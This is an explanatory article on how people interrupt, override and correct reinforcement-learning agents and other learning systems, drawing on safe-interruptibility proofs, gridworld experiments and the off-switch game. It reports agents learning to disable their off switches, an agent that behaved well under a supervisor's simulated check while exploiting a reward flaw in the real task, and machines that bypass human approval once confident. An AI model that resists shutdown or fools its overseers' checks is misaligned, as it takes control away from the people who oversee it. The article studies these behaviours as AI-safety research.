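# Human override and correction of self-learning systems with probabilistic outputs

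## What it means to override a system that learns

A person overrides an automated system by setting aside something it has done or is about to do. A machine whose behaviour never changes, such as a lift, runs as it did before once someone releases the emergency stop. A self-learning system keeps changing its behaviour based on data gathered in use or in training. Examples include a robot arm that adjusts its movements after each attempt and a hospital risk score that statisticians refit every year on new patients. Intervening in such a system can change how it behaves later, whether or not the person intended that.

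The idea of controlling intelligent machines with a switch goes back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing spoke in a radio address of "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, quotes the address. Cutting the power is one of several ways people intervene in such systems, and its effects depend on how the system learns.

### The learning loop

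Much of the theory uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* divides the process into discrete steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. It then adjusts its rule for choosing actions and repeats the cycle.

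That rule, called the policy, gives the probability of each possible action in every state. An agent whose policy assigns 0.9 to "left" and 0.1 to "right" will therefore turn right about one time in ten at the same spot. Some of this variety is useful because an agent that never tries anything new cannot discover a better action. The reward measures how good the chosen action was but, as Barto points out, does not indicate which action would have been best, so a person who knows the better action has to convey it in some other way.

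The agent's objective is the sum of rewards over time, and an action with a poor immediate reward may be the right one if it opens the way to larger rewards later. Since the sum could run on for ever, designers usually discount it. They choose a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by it once for every further step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the tenth step counts for about 0.39, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. The choice of γ matters for override because an agent that is stopped usually loses rewards it would have collected later. The closer γ is to 1, the more that loss affects what the agent learns.

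The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3.

Suppose the agent estimates the discounted reward it can expect from each battery level, currently 5 for high and 4 for low, with γ = 0.9. It searches on a low battery, the battery dies, and a caretaker rescues it. This experience puts the value of a low battery at −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, below the estimate of 4. The agent learns through thousands of small adjustments to its estimates. A standard update rule, which Barto presents as temporal-difference learning, moves the old estimate a fraction of the way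 towards the new figure. If the fraction is one tenth, the estimate falls from 4 to 3.75.

A hospital risk score goes through the same loop more slowly. The score estimates patients' risk, clinicians respond to it, the patients' outcomes enter the records, and people later update the score by refitting it.

### Four ways to intervene

Everyday speech uses "override" for four acts that enter this loop at different places.

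An interruption stops the system or takes control away from it for a time, so the action its policy would have produced does not happen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives routine maintenance, upgrades and imminent danger as reasons for wanting this power. It also explains that interrupting a learning system is awkward because the system then sees different data from what it would have seen otherwise. A system is safely interruptible if the policy it finally learns is as good as it would have been without interruptions.

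An override in the narrow sense replaces one output with another. The can-collecting robot is about to search on a low battery, and the caretaker sends it home to recharge instead. The caretaker may only want to avoid a walk down the corridor, but the robot still updates its estimate of what a low battery is worth. This time the reward is 0 and the battery is high again, which puts the value of a low battery at 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate rises from 4 to 4.05. The estimate now reflects the caretaker's help as well as the robot's own choices, and it will be too high on a night when the caretaker is away.

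Logging the wrong action can make this worse. In one of the designs Barto describes, a better-than-expected result makes the recorded action more likely in future. If the log records searching, which the robot's policy chose, instead of the trip home that actually took place, a good result makes the robot more likely to search, which is what the caretaker stepped in to prevent. Whoever builds the system has to decide whether to log the policy's action or the caretaker's.

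A correction, by contrast, is a person's intervention at the update, meant to change later behaviour. The person can change the reward, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests a negative one for the robot "when somebody yells at it". They can also demonstrate the right action, add or relabel examples before retraining, or edit the learned numbers directly. Developers of chat models correct them on a large scale by training them on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of the models' answers. A correction can change the wrong behaviour, because a reward reaches the agent as a bare number. Barto counts dividing credit for that number among the many decisions that led up to it as one of the field's main difficulties. If someone shouts at a robot after a collision, the penalty might count against the last turn, the speed, or the decision to enter the room.

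A rollback replaces the current policy with a stored earlier version. This removes everything the system has learned since that version was saved, both useful and harmful. It does not undo actions the system has already taken, such as sending messages or treating patients, and the fault may well return if learning resumes with the same rewards in the same environment. Operators also need a stored copy that they know predates the fault, which is hard to establish when the fault appears only rarely.

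One action can do several of these things. A driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car interrupts the system and substitutes a different steering angle. If the manufacturer later trains the system on the recording, the driver's action also becomes a correction, though the driver may never know it.

### Two senses of a probabilistic output

An output can be probabilistic because the system draws it at random. The policy with 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right works this way, and so do language models, the programs behind chat services. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, so in theory the same question should get the same answer every time.

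In practice, the same prompt often does not produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. On a typical server, the order depends on how many users' requests the server processes together. A user's answer can therefore change with how busy the server is, which the user cannot see.

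One answer therefore reveals little about the safety of the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a model the same prompts 100 times each and counted unsafe or otherwise failed responses. The failure rate was about 7.6% at temperature 1 and about 5.5% at temperature 0, so reducing the randomness did not eliminate failures. These figures are averages over a set of prompts in a single-author preprint, and the rate for any one prompt may be very different. A person who overrides a bad answer by deleting it and asking again discards one sample but does not change the distribution it came from.

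An output can also be probabilistic because it states a probability. A hospital score that gives a patient a risk of 0.3 may return the same figure every time someone enters the same data. The uncertainty is about what will happen to the patient. No single outcome can show that the figure is wrong, since a risk of 0.3 means the event may or may not happen. People can check the score's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the score is well calibrated, then in a large group of patients with a risk of 0.3, about 30 in every 100 will have the event.

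Judging calibration takes many cases. Even if a score is perfectly calibrated, the number of events among 100 patients scored 0.3 will usually vary between 21 and 39 by chance. Calibration is also not enough to make a score useful. If 30% of all patients have the event, a score that assigns 0.3 to everyone is calibrated but does not help a doctor tell which patients are at higher risk.

Overriding a stated probability differs from overriding a sampled output because the probability has no effect until a person, or a cut-off set by a person, turns it into a decision. A doctor who treats a patient scored as "low-risk" usually leaves the score unchanged and replaces the decision that would have followed from it. A single outcome cannot show whether that was wise.

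### Why one clean trial proves little

Suppose an operator sees a fault, corrects the system and tries it once more, and it behaves properly. If the fault occurred with probability 0.002 per use before the correction, the system would pass this trial 998 times in 1,000 even if the correction had no effect, so the pass is almost no evidence that the correction worked.

A fault this rare is still likely to occur when a system is used at scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) expresses the risk of at least one failure over many uses as one minus the probability that every use goes well. For 1,000 independent uses, each with a 0.002 chance of failure, the risk is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An operator who tests the system a handful of times will therefore probably miss a failure that the public is likely to see over thousands of uses.

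Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem in small drug trials, where no patient suffers a side effect and somebody concludes that the drug is safe. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate still compatible with those results at 95% confidence. For 300 trials the limit is 0.99%, and for more than about 30 trials 3/n is a good approximation.

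Therefore, 300 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. The fault in the example had a rate of 0.2% to begin with, so a correction that did nothing would still have about a 55% chance of producing 300 clean trials. To bring the upper limit down to 0.2%, the operator needs roughly 1,500 trials without a failure.

Even that calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same task often are not. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports a rule that an AI agent never broke in 456 runs, but those runs came from only 114 distinct tasks. Counting each task as one independent unit gives an upper limit of 2.6% on the violation rate, compared with 0.66% if every run is counted as independent, a figure the paper calls optimistic. A clean record also depends on how carefully people looked for violations.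 *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who meet a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

Better-targeted tests can reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of a clean result depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe system would behave under the test. If the 0.002 in the example comes from a situation that arises in one use in 100 and goes wrong one time in five, the operator can replay that situation. Fourteen clean replays would have only about a 4% chance of occurring if the correction had done nothing. However, the operator must know what triggers the fault, and the replays don't test for other triggers. Kaur also notes that one reproduced failure shows a system is capable of it, whereas no number of clean trials can rule it out.

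When the trigger is unknown, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a modest test set. They estimate the probability that each query draws out the unwanted behaviour, then project from the ten highest values to much larger numbers of queries. They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to leave a system running.

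All these methods assume a fixed failure rate, but a self-learning system that updates between trials may have a different rate at the end of the test than at the start. The operator can freeze the system during testing, though the result then applies to the frozen version and becomes weaker evidence once learning resumes.

Controlling a system of this kind therefore raises three questions. How do people keep the power to intervene as the system changes? How does an intervention change later performance, including performance that nobody meant to affect? And what can people infer from the outcome about long-run capability, meaning how well the system can do once its learning has settled?

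## A learning agent that is interrupted mid-task

The simplest case is a single reinforcement-learning agent that an operator sometimes stops while it is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward for the trip. This lowers the average reward for a trip from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

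The operator wanted to keep the robot dry but has taught it to neglect its main job. If the robot could reach its own stop button, it might learn to disable the button through the same calculation. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules under which interruptions have neither effect. They assume that the designer has already chosen the right reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from being interrupted.

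### The interruption scheme

Their first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, and not as an event in its surroundings. A function I signals when to interrupt, with a value between 0 and 1 for each history h of actions and observations. It might equal 1 when an operator presses a button or when sensors detect a cliff edge. An interruption policy, π_INT, then controls the agent, for instance by halting it or backing it away from the edge. The remaining element, θ (theta), is the probability that a signal takes effect. If π is the policy the agent has learned, the probability that it takes action a is

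θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h)

Suppose π assigns 0.9 to "left" and 0.1 to "right", π_INT always halts the agent, and θ is 0.8. When the operator presses the button, the agent halts with probability 0.8, turns left with probability 0.18 and turns right with probability 0.02. The software draws again at every step, so if the operator holds the button for three steps, the agent has a 0.8% chance of not halting at any of them.

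Keeping θ below 1 lets the agent explore, although an operator would prefer a button that always works. If interruptions near the cliff always took effect, the agent would never try its own actions there and could not learn their value. The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. One schedule that meets this condition sets both the exploration rate (the share of steps on which the agent acts at random) and 1 − θ to 1/√n at the nth visit to a state. The probability of a random step that no interruption blocks is then at least 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which ensures that the agent keeps trying every action. If 1 − θ shrank like 1/n instead, the corresponding sum would be finite and the proof would fail.

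Under this schedule, θ reaches 0.9 at the hundredth visit and 0.99 at the ten-thousandth, but at the first visit it is 0, so the button does nothing. Designers can reduce this problem by multiplying 1 − θ by a small constant. With a constant of 0.01, 99% of signals take effect from the first visit, though the agent then explores the affected states at about a hundredth of the original rate.

Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some schedule with θ rising to 1 lets it learn to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The strong version requires the shortfall from the best possible value to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time.

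### A shortfall that never closes

An agent can fail this test by correctly maximising its reward, as a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5 shows. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a gives 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption, which happens only in this state, forces the agent to take action b, which gives 0.

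Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With θ at 0.5, the average reward at the second step drops to 0.5. The policy would then be worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75 if no more interruptions followed, but more do, so its true value is lower. Taking b every time is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore settles on b, which is the better choice as long as the interruptions continue. Its policy stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum however long it runs. It also never enters the state where the operator could interrupt it, so the intervention rate (the share of steps on which a human takes over) falls to zero. Someone who watched only that rate might mistake the fall for progress.

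### Which action enters the update

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the old estimate a fraction α towards a new figure, where r is the reward and s′ the next state:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·(highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, action actually taken next)]

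The Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action in the next state, regardless of what the agent does there. Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next. During an interruption, π_INT chooses that action, so the interruption affects Sarsa's estimates.

In the two-state example, suppose both algorithms start with the correct estimates for a world without interruptions, which in the second state are 2 for a and 1 for b. When the agent takes a in the first state, Q-learning moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not an interruption follows. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 2 if there is no interruption and towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if there is one. With θ at 0.5, these two targets average 1.75. The Sarsa estimate for b in the first state is still 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the Sarsa agent switches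 to b, whose estimate then settles at 1.8.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. They show that a small change gives Sarsa the strong property. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, draws the action in the last term of the update rule from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has imposed a different action.

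They also prove the weak property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They present it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its reward. The proof shows that a highly capable agent can be indifferent to interruption, but not how often this will be true of agents that people train.

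### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put these results into a more general framework. They add a function to the usual description of a learning problem, P_A(a|π, s), which gives the probability that action a is carried out when an agent with policy π is in state s. The function can represent an operator's override, a worn motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. They call the policy the agent has learned its virtual policy, and the behaviour that results after any modification its empirical policy.

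In ordinary reinforcement learning, several mathematical objectives lead to the same best policy. Once something can modify the agent's actions, they no longer agree.

Reward maximisation ranks policies by the total reward they collect. Evolution strategies use this objective, trying many slightly different policies and moving towards the more successful ones. Langlois and Everitt show that it selects the best policy for the world with the modifications included. Q-learning is based on Bellman optimality, which defines an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The Bellman equation does not include P_A, which describes how actions are modified, so its solution is the best policy for a world in which nothing modifies the agent's actions.

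The next action in Sarsa's equation can be either the one the virtual policy would choose or the one carried out. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa, which leads to the same policy as Q-learning. The second, Empirical Sarsa, correctly estimates the value of the behaviour that results from the modifications. An agent trained with it allows for modifications at later steps but picks its current action as if that action were certain to be carried out. Empirical Sarsa's objective may have no solution. In one constructed case, an override occurs only when the policy picks a particular action with certainty, and no policy satisfies the equations.

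An agent can gain reward by avoiding modifications in two ways. It can steer towards situations where modifications are less likely, for example by disabling a switch, or adopt a policy that does not trigger them. Reward maximisation favours both, Empirical Sarsa's objective favours only the first, and the objectives of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa favour neither.

An agent's response to interruptions depends on the objective its algorithm pursues. For Sarsa-type algorithms, the response depends on which next action the update uses. This analysis corrected an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who had attributed differences in response to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa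 is a counterexample to their explanation because it is on-policy and still ignores modifications. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they both respond to modifications, and do so differently.

### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues tested interruptibility in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point at every step. Its shortest path runs through a corridor with an interruption square, where it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. The detour loses a few points but removes the 50% chance of missing the goal, so pressing the button raises the agent's expected score.

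The researchers trained two deep reinforcement-learning agents for a million steps each. These agents use neural networks instead of a table of estimates. A2C, an on-policy algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. They ran each agent with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe training that went reasonably well.

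Rainbow's result depended on logging the action that the interruption imposed, not the one the agent chose. The builder of the can-collecting robot faced the same choice about what to log. When the interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", the program had to record "up", and the researchers had to change their code to do this.

A second gridworld tests the opposite skill. The agent can collect gold worth 50, and on the way it can drink whisky for an extra 5. After drinking, it acts at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold, so the sensible policy is to avoid the whisky. Rainbow drank it, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on the off-switch task and a simplified version of the whisky task, with 15 training runs each, and found the same trade-off throughout.

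| Algorithm | Policy its objective selects | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best if nothing modified its actions | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Best if nothing modified its actions | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Allows for modifications at later steps only | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Best with all modifications included | Yes | No |

These algorithms treat an operator's override and the effects of drink as the same kind of event, since in both cases the agent does something its policy did not choose. Each algorithm either allows for such events or ignores them. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by logging the two events differently. If the log records the action the drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.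 For an override, the log should record the action actually carried out, so that Q-learning ignores the intervention. The designer therefore has to know in advance which events are legitimate interventions and which are damage.

Langlois and Everitt also built a task with a flawed reward and a supervisor who checks the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it act. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw openly, so the supervisor consistently stopped them. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by finding a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt prefer the algorithms that earned less, because they exposed the flaw to the supervisor. The toy task has only three states, but the pattern held in all 100 training runs.

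### Continuing the task in simulation

Hiding an interruption from the agent can also keep it out of the agent's learning. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) object that the schedule for θ has to be found by trial and error. They propose a stop button that switches the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation of its task. The operator then moves the physical robot to safety while the learning program keeps collecting simulated reward.

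In the gridworld, the agent earns 10 for each step at its work station and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human passes the button and sometimes presses it, which sends the agent away from the station. Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 over 1,000 steps. When it was interrupted during training, it learned to disable the button and earned 9,945. With the simulation in place, it left the button alone and its recorded reward was again 9,967, even though the robot spent 263 steps away from its station.

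The agent that disabled the button was using Q-learning, but this probably doesn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof, which covers only interruptions that replace the agent's actions and are recorded as actions. Remote control probably changed the robot's position without being recorded as an action, so the algorithm treated the loss as a property of the world.

Handing control back also needs care, because the robot loses reward while it travels back to its station. Riedl and Harrison let one copy of the agent continue learning in the simulation while a second copy, which does not learn, drives the robot back. Without this step, the agent still left the button alone in the original layout. When the researchers moved the button by one square and removed the penalty for being away from the station, the agent disabled the button every time. The full procedure passed that test too, but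 it relies on a simulation the agent cannot distinguish from reality. Such a simulation is easy to build for a grid but much harder for a robot with cameras in a busy building.

### Several agents learning together

Learning rules that work for one agent can fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more from the higher speed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam then becomes too afraid to use his brake, even on a snowy road, although it still works.

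The agents keep adapting to one another, so there may be no fixed optimal policy to compare them with. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility in terms of individual updates. The agents must keep exploring everything, and the probability of each possible update, given the current estimates, the state and the recorded action, must not depend on θ.

Agents that observe everyone's actions meet this condition if they use a rule such as Q-learning, but agents that observe only their own actions do not. The proof uses two agents that each earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. The second agent currently favours 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. If the first agent chooses 0, it earns the reward only when the second agent explores, picks 0 at random and is not interrupted. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the probability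 of this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when the interruption probability θ is 0.9. The first agent's estimate of the reward for choosing 0 therefore depends on interruptions it cannot see.

The remedy is to signal every agent whenever someone interrupts any of them, so that the learning program can drop those steps from the data. Dropping data is not always safe. If a program deleted every step that led to a particular state, the agent would learn as though it could not reach that state. The method works here because interruptions depend on the situation and the chosen action, not on the outcome. Even then, interruptions may give the agents more practice in some situations than in others and so influence which of several stable patterns of behaviour they settle into.

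### The price of ignoring interruptions

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. A robot that can break beyond repair violates this assumption, and preventing such damage is a main reason to have a stop button. For the idealised agent in more general environments, the definition compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the same history, so an accident that has already happened does not count against the agent. The guarantees also hold only in the limit of endless learning and do not specify when the effects of interruptions will have faded.

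An agent that does not learn from interruptions keeps provoking them. Riedl and Harrison trained one agent without any interruptions and then had the simulated human press the button 50 times in a trial. Its reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655, a loss of 43%, and it never disabled the button. This is the desired result for human control, but nothing in the agent's learning rule would help it work in a way that required fewer stops. By contrast, some methods, such as those for correcting robot arms, treat a human takeover as something to learn from.

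Scheduled interruptions expose the same weakness. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its operators switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but nothing in a policy that is optimal assuming no interruptions would make it do so. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Indifference to being stopped is also weaker than a positive reason to accept a stop, which is the subject of the off-switch game. Recent guidance therefore does not rely on the learning rule alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to place those controls outside the agent's reasoning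 loop. Doing so would remove the button from the gridworld, but it would not stop Bob's car from tailgating.

### Overrides in deep reinforcement learning

Much recent work on deep reinforcement learning concerns safety filters, programs that check every proposed action and replace the unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such overrides need not slow learning or limit what the agent can achieve, though many engineers expect them to. The paper's filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe forever. An agent that learns the best policy under this filter, and keeps the filter in use, performs as well in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. In experiments on a standard set of simulated tasks, filtered agents never violated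 the safety constraints during training, and by the end of training they performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, it never changes and every training episode starts in a safe state. Human supervisors meet none of the requirements for a perfect filter, since they tire, change their minds and stop machines unnecessarily. A filter that blocks some safe actions may rule out the best safe policy. The comparison also includes only safe policies, so an unsafe agent might still score higher.

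Oh and colleagues' guarantee applies to the agent and filter together, whereas safe interruptibility concerns how well the agent would perform if the interruptions stopped. The difference matters in practice because a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The book recommends training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the actions actually carried out. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained this way estimates the value of the filtered behaviour, so its estimates do not establish what the agent would do with the filter switched off.

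Overrides can also withhold information a policy needs to improve. When a filter switches abruptly to a fixed fallback action, many different unsafe proposals lead to the same result. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the agent then learns little about how to change its policy to avoid the next intervention.

Some designers want the agent to adapt to the filter. *FAITH* (2026) adjusts the probability of the action the policy proposed based on the reward that followed the filtered action. As in the whisky example, this treats the override as part of the environment. That is reasonable for an automatic filter the agent cannot disable, but if a human operates the override and the agent can reach the switch, the same method could teach it to avoid being stopped. The theorem's requirement of a perfect filter also matters here. Langlois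 and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was itself a trained network.

An interruption can also harm an agent's performance after training, if the agent has a memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones that fly to a destination among other aircraft. Their sensors give an incomplete picture, so the network keeps a running summary of what it has observed. During an override, the summary continues to update, but with observations from a flight path that someone else is choosing. Conrad and colleagues found that the summary then contained less usable information about the task, and that the risk of collision rose after the drone regained control. The disturbance could persist because the drone's next actions changed its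 path, and therefore the observations entering the summary.

The researchers tested three designs that give the network information about the interruption, for example through a separate memory. Compared with an ordinary network with memory, the best design reduced collisions after an interruption by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, without reducing performance on uninterrupted flights. These results come from a simplified simulation with a single controlled aircraft, but they still complicate the idea that an agent should be unaware of interruptions. Being stopped should not lower a safely interruptible agent's value estimates, but the agent may need to remember that it was stopped so that it can resume the task safely.

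## The off-switch game

A safely interruptible agent has no incentive either to resist a stop or to allow one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the off-switch game to look for conditions under which a machine does better by its own objective if it leaves its off switch working. They assume that nobody can write down the right objective exactly, whereas Orseau and Armstrong took the right reward as given. The machine starts out uncertain about what the human wants and can treat her use of the switch as evidence.

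### Act, wait or switch off

The game lasts one round and has two players, a human and a machine. The machine can take an action whose value to the human is a number U. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over the possible values of U.

The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or presses the switch, for a payoff of 0. Both players receive the same payoff because the machine's objective is to maximise value for the human.

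Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. Waiting is then worth the average of π(U)·U over the machine's distribution. A machine that did not wait would act if the average of U were positive and switch itself off if it were negative. The incentive to wait, Δ (delta), is the difference between these two values, where E stands for the average:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

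Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action proceed if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the losses from bad actions, and compared with switching off, it adds the gains from good ones. Neither amount can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. The paper proves this as Theorem 1, which also shows that Δ is strictly positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad values of U. Even a machine that assigns a 99% probability to its action being good does better by waiting, because the human will stop it in the remaining 1% of cases. The same reasoning underlies a general result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

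The theorem depends on use of the switch being related to U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of the average of U, which is never more than the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

A machine that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. If U is positive, waiting is worth π(U)·U and acting is worth U, so Δ = −U·(1 − π(U)). This is zero if the human is sure to approve and negative if she might press the switch by mistake. If U is negative, the alternative to waiting is to switch off, and Δ = π(U)·U, which is negative unless she is sure to press. This gives Corollary 1 of the paper, which states that waiting is optimal for a machine certain of the objective only if the human is rational. The calculation is the same when the machine's certainty is misplaced, so the machine may bypass the human when she most needs the switch.

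### How learning erodes the reason to wait

An example with invented numbers shows how much human error a machine will tolerate. An action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. If the machine waits for the human's decision, it gains 10 with probability p(1 − e), when she approves a good action, and loses 10 with probability (1 − p)e, when she approves a bad one.

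Waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the machine's probability p that its action is good is above one half, acting has a higher expected payoff than switching off. Waiting for the human to decide is better than acting only if the human's error rate e is below 1 − p. That limit is 40% when p = 0.6 and falls to 5% when p = 0.95.

Above the threshold, the human's answer no longer changes which choice the machine calculates to be best. If a human who errs 10% of the time presses the switch when p is 0.6, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers p to 0.14, and stopping becomes the best choice by the machine's estimate. If she presses it when p is 0.95, p falls only to 0.68, and acting is still the best choice. In that case, a machine that left the switch connected would be submitting to a decision it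 calculates to be a mistake.

A machine can cross this threshold quickly as it learns. Suppose p is 0.6 and the human approves the action. That one approval raises p to 0.93, at which point waiting is better than acting only if her error rate is below 7%. When the same choice comes up again, acting is worth 8.6 and waiting 8.3, so the machine acts without asking her.

Whether the machine should defer depends on the stakes as well as the probability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any distribution over U and any pattern of human error. The formula uses five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and the human's reliability in each case. If a bad action in the example loses 100 instead of 10, a machine at p = 0.95 defers to a human who errs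 up to 34% of the time. The machine therefore defers to less reliable humans when failures are rare but severe, provided it has estimated the severity correctly.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human who approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β (beta) means a less reliable human. At β = 1, she approves an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and an action worth +5 more than 99% of the time. If the machine's distribution over U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

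Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

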